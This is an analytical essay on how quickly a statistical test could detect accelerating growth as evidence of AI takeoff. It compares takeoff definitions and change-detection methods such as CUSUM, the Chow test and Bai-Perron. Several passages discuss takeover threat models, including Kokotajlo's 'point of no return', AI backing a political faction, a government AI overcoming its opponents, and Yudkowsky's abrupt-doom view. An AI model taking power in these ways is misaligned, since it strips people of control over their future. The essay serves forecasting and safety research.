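# How quickly accelerating growth can be detected, as a test of AI takeoff speed

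## What it means to detect a change in growth

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with modest effects to artificial intelligence that transforms the economy or its own development, and takeoff speed is how long this transition takes. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. However, the start and end of a takeoff have no agreed definition. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, so two people could observe the same events and disagree about whether a takeoff had begun.

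Data on growth rates could settle the matter, because the usual argument for takeoff is about growth. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI and so shortens the job slightly. Later systems might do 5% of the work, or half, and each step would speed up the next. If that happens, AI capability should improve faster, and in time the economy should grow faster too. Several definitions of takeoff therefore refer to a change in growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff by how quickly world output doubles.

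AI companies have also written rates of progress into their safety policies, as thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. Anthropic's refers to "double the rate of progress" expected without much help from AI. OpenAI's refers to a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". To keep these commitments, companies need a way to tell that the rate has changed, and so do outsiders who want to check on them.

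### Three shapes of change

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period. At 3% a year, 100 becomes 103, then 106.1, then 109.3, and doubles about every 23 years. If Y(0) is the starting value and g the growth rate, then

log Y(t) = log Y(0) + t × log(1 + g),

which is the equation of a straight line in t. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line whose slope depends on the growth rate. Going from 3% to 6% a year almost doubles the slope and cuts the doubling time to about 12 years.

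Suppose that a series has grown 3% a year for decades and now stands at 100. In a *growth-rate shift*, it grows 6% a year from now on. In a *level shift*, it gets an extra 3% in the first year only, then returns to growing 3% a year. In *hyperbolic growth*, its growth rate rises as it gets larger. The hyperbolic column below gives its size after t years as 1,750 / (17.5 − t), so its growth rate at any moment is its size divided by 1,750, which is 5.7% a year at a size of 100 and 11.4% at 200.

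| Years after the change | No change | Level shift | Growth-rate shift | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 103.0 | 106.1 | 106.0 | 106.1 |
| 2 | 106.1 | 109.3 | 112.4 | 112.9 |
| 3 | 109.3 | 112.6 | 119.1 | 120.7 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 119.4 | 133.8 | 140.0 |
| 10 | 134.4 | 138.4 | 179.1 | 233.3 |
| 15 | 155.8 | 160.5 | 239.7 | 700.0 |

After one year the three changes produce almost the same figure. If chance can move each figure by up to two points either way, an observer in year 1 cannot be sure that anything has changed, because the ranges around 103 and 106 overlap. By year 2 the growth-rate shift has moved the figure above the range that the old trend allows, but it could still be mistaken for a level shift until year 3. The observer cannot tell steady 6% growth from hyperbolic growth until year 5, when the hyperbolic series is already more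 than a quarter of the way to the point where it becomes infinite.

The hyperbolic series first doubles in 8.75 years, then in about 4.4, then in 2.2. These shrinking intervals add up to 17.5 years, at which point the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can reach infinity, so the formula must fail before then. On a log scale, the hyperbolic curve steepens towards the vertical, whereas a growth-rate shift is a single kink and a level shift is a step between two parallel lines. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes fast takeoff as hyperbolic growth, with capabilities that double first in a year, then in a month, then in a week.

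Early data can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that growth will soon level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a curve that levels off to capability scores that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had fitted with an exponential. The paper's forecast flattens in the near future, whereas METR's climbs ever faster. That flattening has not happened. METR reported in November 2026 that its measure, the length of task a model can complete, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

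### Delay, false alarms and power

*Detection delay* is the time between a true change and the moment an observer, following some rule, declares it. A *false alarm* is a declaration made when no change has happened. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that an observer can reduce the delay to zero by declaring the change too early, but this produces a false alarm. A delay is therefore meaningful only if one also knows how often the same rule produces false alarms. For a single test, the natural measure is the probability of a false alarm. For monitoring that continues for years, where a change could come at any date, statisticians usually quote the mean time between false alarms.

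A very simple rule shows how these quantities pull against each other. Let growth average 3% a year, with random variation that has a standard deviation of two percentage points and no connection between one year and the next. The observer draws a line and declares a change in the first year that growth exceeds it. If growth then shifts to an average of 6%, the normal distribution gives these results:

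| Alarm line | Mean time between false alarms | Average delay | Power within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 years | 1.4 years | 97% |
| 6% | 15 years | 2.0 years | 88% |
| 7% | 44 years | 3.2 years | 67% |
| 8% | 161 years | 6.3 years | 40% |

Raising the line from 5% to 8% makes false alarms about 25 times rarer and the delay more than four times longer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls rules like those at the top of the table "trigger-happy". There are better rules, such as CUSUM, which accumulates evidence from one period to the next, while the rule above uses only the current year's growth. But CUSUM also has a threshold, and raising it likewise makes false alarms rarer and the delay longer.

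Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show this on simulated data in which the average moves from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th observation, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it had already set off a false alarm at observation 112, almost 400 observations before the shift. Veeravalli and Banerjee ran a different rule on data with the same shift and needed about 500 observations. Part of that difference is luck, since each figure comes from a single run. A rule's average delay over many runs would be more informative.

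False alarms also become more likely when an observer watches many series at once. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* monitors twelve indicators for signs that takeoff has reached the US economy, including output growth, productivity, interest rates and electricity generation. It compares each indicator with simulations in which the indicator's trend goes flat after 2010. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An indicator whose trend did go flat should therefore give a "strong" reading about 5% of the time. If all twelve trends had gone flat and the indicators were independent, the chance of at least one "strong" reading would be about 46%.

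The tracker currently has two strong readings, three mild and seven neutral, and the Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. That seems right. The two strong readings are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have kept rising as before. The Lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, even though it isn't a change in growth.

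### Hindsight and real time

Xie and colleagues treat offline and sequential detection as separate problems. *Offline* detection finds and dates a change in a complete record, with data on both sides of the suspected break. *Sequential* detection requires a decision after each new figure about whether to raise the alarm or wait for another, when only a few points have come in since the suspected break.

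Recessions give the best-documented comparison. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the official dates. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee works retrospectively and waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred. Since 1978, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, this has taken between 4 and 12 months for the peaks at which recessions begin, and between 8 and 21 months for the troughs at which recoveries begin. The committee has not had to change any date in that time. Its very strict standard delays confirmation, and recoveries take about twice as long to confirm as downturns.

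Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, tried to do better with an algorithm that uses unemployment and job vacancies, and tested it on the six recessions since 1978 using only the data that came before each one. Its first warning preceded the NBER's announcement every time, by 5.2 months on average. The final warnings, which signal certainty, came later, on average 4.8 months after the onset of a recession, compared with 6.3 months for the NBER, counting from the month after the peak. It also gave one false alarm, during the labour market slowdown of 2023–2024.

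Two of the difficulties Michaillat describes apply to any test of growth. First, statistical agencies revise their figures, so *real-time data*, the figures available when the observer had to judge, can differ from those in today's databases. In January 2002 the published GDP figures gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year the revised figures showed output falling in three successive quarters of 2001. Second, a rule can fit the past perfectly and still fail. Michaillat built 95,832 indicators from the two labour market series and found 1,028 that catch every recession from 1929 to 2025 without a false alarm. The indicator that the simulation relied on from 1995 to 2022 also had a perfect record until the 2023–2024 slowdown triggered a false alarm. Michaillat could learn from fifteen recessions, but there has been no AI takeoff to learn from.

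A date estimated in hindsight for a change in growth can be earlier than the date when anyone could have detected it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many AI tests on one scale and estimated that the best models' scores began rising 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, but nobody could have known this at the time. The paper came out in December 2025, and in simulations without any acceleration its method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

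### The time left to act

A warning is useful if it leaves time to act. *Lead time* is the time between detection and the event the test is meant to warn of. A fairly accurate signal can have no lead time. For example, the Dallas Fed examined a half-point rise in US unemployment as a sign of recession and found that it coincided with slower output growth or came after it.

Designers of warning systems for banking crises have had to specify how much lead time they need. Coudert and Idier (2017) call for a horizon of at least one to three years, because requiring banks to hold more capital takes time to affect lending and would make matters worse if done just before a crisis. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, argues more generally that such indicators should suit the decision the policymaker faces, including its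 timing.

The same standard suits a test of takeoff. The detection delay must be shorter than the time left to act, at a false alarm rate that users can tolerate. Suppose growth shifts from 3% to 6%, an event that requires a response follows four years later, and the response takes a year to organise. The alarm must then come within three years. If users can tolerate one false alarm in forty years, the simple rule above needs a threshold of 7% or higher. A 7% threshold detects two in three shifts within three years, but its average delay of 3.2 years is slightly too long. Thresholds of 5% and 6% are fast enough but produce far too many false alarms.

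An observer can also lose the time by choosing a poor baseline, even when the data have no noise. Take the hyperbolic series again, and suppose an alarm goes off when a year's growth is at least double the baseline. If the baseline is fixed at the first year's growth of 6.1%, the alarm goes off in year 10, when growth reaches 13.3%. If the observer instead compares each year's growth with growth three years earlier, it doesn't go off until year 15, nine months before the series passes 1,000, ten times its starting size. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period because a steady acceleration may never show up as a break against a baseline that keeps rising.

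## Turning definitions of takeoff into testable rules

To test for takeoff, an observer needs a series of figures, an event in that series that counts as takeoff, and a date when the observer can tell that the event has happened. Most definitions include only some of these. Two of the best-known come from Bostrom and Christiano. Two more come from Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who both worked on AI forecasts at the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters also often use growth of 30% a year as the threshold.

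| Definition | Series needed | Event that counts | Earliest date to declare it | Left vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Machine intelligence | AI passes the first level, then the second | The day AI becomes superintelligent | Both levels |
| Christiano: a 4-year doubling before a 1-year doubling | World output, net of inflation | Output doubles within 4 years (slow takeoff), or within 1 year with no earlier 4-year doubling (fast takeoff) | The end of the doubling | Which goods count, and whether the two periods may overlap |
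| Cotra: tenfold faster growth | World output if firms used AI wherever it paid | Growth rises from about 3% to 30% a year | When AI has the ability, perhaps before output changes | The baseline, and what full use would achieve |
| Growth of 30% a year | World output, net of inflation | A year's output is 30% above the earlier peak | Publication of that year's figures | Whether AI was the cause |
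| Davidson: time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Share of tasks that AI could automate | The share passes 20%, then 100% | The day the share reaches 100% | The list of tasks, and the cost of doing them |

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's three durations leave gaps. He defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days and a moderate one as lasting months or years, so a three-week takeoff is neither. If AI reached human level last year and superintelligence has not arrived, an observer can already rule out a fast takeoff. But nobody can confirm a fast takeoff until it is over, so confirmation gives no advance warning.

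The two levels are a bigger problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra calls both terms "very slippery" and says that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it. A milder version arrives sooner, so the takeoff that follows it looks longer.

Bostrom also describes crossover, the point after which the AI itself does most of the work of improving itself. Crossover might be easier to observe because it concerns the share of work done rather than the level of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates it with Google. If Google makes searching 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is far from crossover.

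Cotra prefers to define takeoff by its results. The definition covers progress in batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and similar technologies once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. Takeoff speed is the number of years of progress made in each calendar year, counted at the average pace of the last 20 years. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve itself for some months, with little visible effect on physical technology, and then deliver centuries of progress within months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff still think the world will become unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect little change in the pace. Takeoff would then appear as a shift in growth rate, which suits a statistical test, but someone must first decide how to combine progress in such different technologies into one average.

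### Doublings of world output

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling takes average growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling takes 100%. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) should come before a two-year doubling (about 41% a year).

In annual figures for the hyperbolic series from the previous section, the first four-year doubling appears in year 14, when the series reaches 500, up from 233 in year 10. An observer can declare a slow takeoff at once, since later growth can't change the verdict. The series first doubles within a single year in year 17, six months before the formula gives infinity, so a takeoff can count as slow under the rule without being slow in the ordinary sense.

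Hyperbolic growth can also produce a fast takeoff if the growth rate rises steeply enough with size. In this series the growth rate is proportional to size. If it were proportional to the square of size, the four-year doubling would end just as the one-year doubling began, and any steeper rise would make the takeoff fast.

The rule must also specify whether the four-year and one-year doublings may overlap. If they may, and whichever ends first decides the matter, almost every takeoff counts as slow. This is because when output reaches twice its level of a year ago, it is already more than twice its level of four years ago, unless the economy shrank between four years ago and one year ago. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids this by requiring the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling starts.

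Even that version can classify a sudden jump as a slow takeoff. In annual figures, an economy that grows 3% a year for three years and then 84% in the fourth doubles in four years. If it then grew 100% in the fifth year, its takeoff would count as slow, although Christiano meant the rule to separate gradual acceleration from a leap.

Christiano's rule also doesn't cover the case where output never doubles within a year. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) put the rule to users of the forecasting website, who gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. On the same site, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) asked only whether a four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and users gave that a 43% chance. Both questions run until 2050, and a four-year doubling that comes before any one-year doubling can't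 be more likely than a four-year doubling of any kind. Either the two groups of forecasters disagreed, or some of the first group assumed that a one-year doubling would happen eventually.

### Tenfold growth and 30% growth

Kokotajlo reports that Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. If growth is now 3% a year, that means 30%. AI could therefore meet the definition while output kept growing at 3%, if laws or habits kept firms from using it. To test this, an observer would have to estimate how fast output would grow with AI in full use, and no statistical agency publishes such a figure.

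Even if the observer drops the assumption and looks at actual growth, the definition needs a baseline, because ten times the normal rate is 20% if that rate is 2% but 35% if it is 3.5%. The definition also marks only the arrival of transformative AI. To measure the speed of takeoff, one has to add an earlier milestone, such as growth of 5%, and count the years between the two.

A fixed threshold of 30% annual growth removes doubt about the baseline. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), Metaculus asked whether growth would reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI, and forecasters gave this a 58% chance. On a literal reading, a rebound could meet this condition. If a war cut output from 100 to 75 and it recovered fully the next year, growth in that year would be 33%. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question for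 a prediction market, rules this out by requiring output to exceed 130% of its peak in all earlier years. It also lists acceptable data sources, including the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations.

With those two additions, the 30% definition is nearly a complete rule, which an observer can apply when the year's figures come out. An observer with quarterly data could decide earlier by comparing each quarter with the highest quarter up to a year before. In the hyperbolic series, growth of 30% first appears in year 15, a year after the four-year doubling. The rule doesn't test whether AI caused the growth, but this matters little at such a rate. Kokotajlo considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing as other possible causes and thinks none of them is likely to have such an effect within twenty years.

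### The share of tasks that AI could automate

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson also considered using the years between 5% and 30% GDP growth, which would be easy to measure, but chose a definition based on AI's abilities because they could grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed any effect on GDP.

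A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does, so it includes part of a plumber's work. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there is also enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI could pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. World GDP is about $100 trillion, and about half of it pays for labour, so automating 20% of that labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

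An observer would struggle to say when AI had crossed either line. Davidson lists three weaknesses: the share of tasks is hard to measure, the economy keeps creating new tasks, and the definition doesn't say how much the AI may cost. Waiting until firms had automated 20% of tasks would be more accurate but slower, because "readily" allows them a year to adapt and they may not have made it a priority. Judging from tests of what AI can do would be faster, but its accuracy depends on how well the tests represent real jobs.

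There may be little time to detect a takeoff. Davidson estimated that the final step to full automation requires about a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. A model of effective compute growth, in which AI speeds up its own development, then gave a median takeoff of about three years. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson gave a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than twenty years. Annual data would miss the shortest of these takeoffs.

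### Would output move in time?

Kokotajlo objects that GDP measures the wrong thing, because what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to happen at the same time has to explain why the abilities and delays should match.

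The point of no return could come before growth accelerates, for several reasons. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years. Taking power could be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

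European colonialism, a precedent Kokotajlo cites, shows that a huge shift in power can come long before a shift in growth. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and it is weak evidence about AI.

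Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return includes smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, several competing projects, and a world that has already become strange. By this standard, Christiano's rule can be wrong in both directions. If new products take years to spread, everyone might be alarmed by AI long before it affects output. Growth might then jump from 3% to 300%, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's rule but a slow one by Kokotajlo's. Or suppose a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon overcomes its opponents, which makes the takeoff fast by Kokotajlo's standard, but its cost holds back growth, so output still doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and Christiano's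 rule classes the takeoff as slow.

Kokotajlo accepts that these five features are hard to judge but would rather sharpen a definition that captures what matters than use a precise one that doesn't. This is a serious drawback for a statistical test, because the definition provides no time series from which to calculate a detection delay or a false alarm rate.

Christiano's case for output starts from the idea that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and almost as useful. AI that can raise growth to, say, 50% should therefore arrive years before AI that can double output in a year. Output should also be a good guide to AI's other effects, including military ones. AI products may reach the market much faster than earlier products, which would shorten the delay that Kokotajlo worries about.

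Christiano argued about this in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, because he thinks regulation holds back much of the economy more than technology does. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment have room to grow, and that the whole world is unlikely to block that growth. He called earning a lot of money "the only general way to assess" whether people care about a technology.

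Yudkowsky also denied that similar technologies must have similar effects. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction dies out if the multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001. Christiano answered that if one AI system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done so years before.

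Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano suggested a year of 10% growth in world output before doom, but thought that it might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. The bet also had a more basic flaw, as Christiano told Yudkowsky: "you don't get to win until doom". If Yudkowsky is right, output will grow normally until everyone is dead, so normal growth can't distinguish his fast takeoff from no takeoff at all. A test based on GDP can detect only the kind of takeoff that Christiano expects, in which growth accelerates visibly first.

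The median forecast on Metaculus was that output would first exceed every previous year's by 25% about 3.4 years after the development of artificial general intelligence, with a range from 1.6 years before it to 13.7 years after. These are only guesses, but they suggest that an observer who waits for output to jump will often be late.

Christiano has also become less sure that takeoff will be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He later raised this to 40–50%, but put most of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff.

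A simple model of Christiano's shows how fast AI output must grow for takeoff to count as fast. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, that human output stays at 100, and that AI output triples every year, from 1.2 to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output then grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. Over the four years before the one-year doubling, it rises from 101 to 200, just short of a doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference. In this model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows more slowly than this and fast if it grows faster. Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than this at the time, but expected other factors to slow the takeoff, such as tasks on which people and AI achieve more together. Whether takeoff counts as fast or slow could also depend on how one values AI research compared with other mental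 work.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

If output may move too late, the alternative is to measure AI's abilities directly, which requires choosing a scale. Suppose the best AI system scores 1 on some test in the first year, then 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 in the following five years.

| Year | Score | Gain in score | Growth in score | Square root of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
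| 2 | 4 | 3 | 300% | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 125% | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 78% | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 56% | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 44% | 6 |

A plot of the scores shows acceleration, a plot of their logarithms shows a slowdown because their growth rate falls, and a plot of their square roots is a straight line that rises by exactly one each year. Any rising series can be made into a straight line by relabeling its values so that the figure for year 1 becomes 1, the figure for year 2 becomes 2, and so on. Relabeling preserves the order of the values but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

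A sharp kink is tougher than a gradual acceleration. Let a series grow 3% a year until it reaches 100, and 6% a year afterwards. The slope ratio, which is the slope after the change divided by the slope before it, depends on the scale and on how much data goes into each slope:

| Scale | One year on each side | Ten years on each side |
|---|---|---|
| The series itself | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Square root | 2.0 | 2.5 |
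| Logarithm | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reciprocal, with its sign reversed | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Close to the change, the slope about doubles on all four scales. A smooth rescaling stretches the scale by nearly the same factor just before and just after the kink, so the ratio of the slopes barely changes. A new scale could hide the kink only if it had a kink at exactly 100. With ten years on each side, however, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 3.1 across the four scales. Real data are noisy, and a test usually needs long stretches on both sides of a suspected break, so a rule that requires the slope to double must specify the scale.

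The logarithm is a natural choice for output. Output has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one year's output is twice another's. The slope on a log scale is the same in dollars or euros. Growth also tends to compound, because people invest part of what they produce. Christiano's definition settles the choice, because it already refers to doublings.

The quantity of output depends on how economists combine different goods. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and half of that goes to goods that AI can make. If AI makes those goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If it makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. Someone with a fixed income of $100 can buy 1.8 baskets in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so a thousandfold difference in the price of AI-made goods changes this measure by only about 10%.

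A benchmark index has no such natural scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score for each model. It assumes that

expected score on a test = S(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. With a equal to 1, a model one unit below the test's difficulty scores 27%, and models at 0, 1 and 2 units above it score 50%, 73% and 88%. The capability steps are equal, but the gains in score are 23, 23 and 15 points. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well and would put the models at different distances from each other.

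The zero and the unit of the index are also conventions. Epoch once gave the model GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150. Changing the zero and the unit does not change the ratio between two slopes, so it can still make sense to say that the index rose twice as fast as before, but not that it grew by 10%.

### The search for a good y-axis

Yudkowsky objected to Christiano by asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Showing that AI progress is speeding up requires a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but isn't 50% better. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made the same point about computers. A machine with twice the computing power seems twice as clever if judged by how many square roots it can calculate in a given time, but it may seem cleverer only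 by a fixed amount if the extra power just extends its weather forecasts by a few days.

Even METR's time horizon, which is in minutes and has a true zero, leaves open which scale to use for measuring progress. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. That gain of 426 minutes was bigger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but on a log scale it was 1.3 doublings. The log scale gives a more believable picture, but nothing in the data requires it. The time people need for a task may itself rise exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in minutes.

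A measure's scale can also have a kink, which could hide or imitate a kink in progress. The mix of tests that Epoch combines changed around 2024, when many new ones appeared, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Developers began to release models trained to reason step by step around the same time, and these models suited the new tests. The speed-up that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024 might therefore come partly from the tests. METR's figures may have a similar problem, because METR joins a collection of very short tasks to a collection of longer ones, and the trend bends near the join. If so, the acceleration in one measure doesn't confirm the acceleration in the other. This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

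Christiano replied to Yudkowsky by proposing quantities that already have units. One can measure how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, or hold resources fixed and measure how fast the quality or revenue of the output rises. In the board game Go, one can track Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. Yudkowsky thought the fall in computing power would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano conceded that the hard part may be combining many tasks into a measure that people care about, and that Elo ratings become very unreliable far above human level. Revenue is in dollars and people care about it, but competition can push a company's earnings far below the value of what it makes.

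Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so early thermometers disagreed slightly, and physicists needed a long time to develop a temperature scale that didn't depend on the liquid. AI researchers might eventually develop a similar scale for capability, but their measures disagree much more than the thermometers did. One rises in roughly a straight line, while another rises exponentially.

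Bostrom's and Davidson's definitions measure the time between two thresholds, so they work on any scale that keeps the values in order. Stretching the vertical axis doesn't change the dates when a series crosses each threshold. These definitions require two well-defined levels, but not a unit for the distance between them. Cotra's unit is a year of progress at the old pace, which makes the old trend a straight line by design, so any acceleration is relative to that trend. This unit works only if someone can say how many years people would have needed without AI, which is a guess for technologies that people were nowhere near building.

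A rule about the slope of an index has neither of these advantages. Its users should at least choose the scale, and the tests behind it, before they see the data. Otherwise they can choose a scale that gives the result they want, whether they hope to find an acceleration or, as an AI company might, hope not to.

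## Choosing a statistical rule

Once observers have chosen a series and a scale, they need a rule for deciding whether growth has accelerated. The choice of rule depends mainly on whether they know the date of the suspected change beforehand, and whether the data are complete or still coming in. Take eight invented years of growth as an example: 3.6%, 0.9%, 5.3%, 2.4%, 6.8%, 5.4%, 4.8% and 6.7%. As in the first section's case, average growth shifts from 3% to 6%, here at the start of year 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points.

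### A change at a known date

Suppose that a powerful AI system came into general use at the end of year 4, and an economist wants to know whether growth has been different since. The *Chow test* compares two descriptions of the data: one average for all eight years, or separate averages for the years before and after. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The misfit of each description is its sum of squared errors (SSE): the gap between each figure and its average, squared and added up. The test statistic is

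F = [(SSE all − SSE before − SSE after) / k] ÷ [(SSE before + SSE after) / (n − 2k)],

where n is the number of figures and k is the number of coefficients fitted to each period. For average growth, k is 1. For a straight line through the logarithm of output, which has a level and a slope, k is 2.

In the example, the SSE is 29.8 for all eight years, 10.4 for the first four and 2.9 for the last four. Splitting the years therefore reduces the total SSE by 16.5, from 29.8 to 13.3, and F = 16.5 ÷ (13.3 / 6) = 7.4. If growth had not changed, F would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the economist can declare a change.

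*Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) includes a test of whether a few new observations come from the same regression as the old ones. With a single new observation, the test amounts to checking whether it falls inside a prediction interval. If growth has averaged 3% over 40 years with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval for next year runs from −1.1% to 7.1%. The upper end is almost the same as the 7% alarm line in the first section.

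The Chow test assumes that the errors are independent and equally variable in both periods. It also assumes that the date of the suspected break was chosen from information outside the data, such as when a war started. An economist does not meet this condition if they see growth pick up in year 5 on a chart and then remember that an AI system came out around that time.

### A change at an unknown date

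If the date is unknown, the obvious solution is to calculate F for every possible date and take the largest value. This is the *sup-F test*, which Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 and Donald Andrews worked out in general form in 1993. With at least two years on each side, the example gives:

| Change at the start of | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4.9 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

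The search finds the right year, but the largest of several test values is more likely to be high by chance than the value at a date chosen in advance, so it has to pass a higher critical value. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives critical values for long series. For one coefficient and a 5% false alarm rate, the critical value is 3.8 at a single date in the middle of the series, 8.7 for a search of the middle 70% and 9.7 for a search of the middle 90%. Someone who searched the middle 70% but used 3.8 would find a break in roughly a third of the series that have none.

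An F of 7.4 is not enough by this standard. The true critical value for eight figures is even higher, just as the critical value for a known date rises from 3.8 in a long series to 6.0 with eight figures. With these figures, the economist can therefore declare a change after naming year 5 in advance, but not after finding it by searching.

A long record may contain several breaks. The *Bai–Perron* method chooses the break dates that minimize the total SSE, with a minimum length for each segment. Sixty annual figures allow more than 32,000 ways to place three breaks, but only 1,830 different segments. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents an algorithm that saves work by calculating each segment's SSE once and then finding the best combination.

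Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the user also has to decide how many to accept. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) recommends first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and five is usually enough. If that test finds evidence of a break, the user can then test whether adding one more improves the fit by more than chance. Starting with a test for a single break is riskier. If growth rises for a decade and then returns to its old rate, the test may find nothing, because neither date divides the record into a slow part and a fast part.

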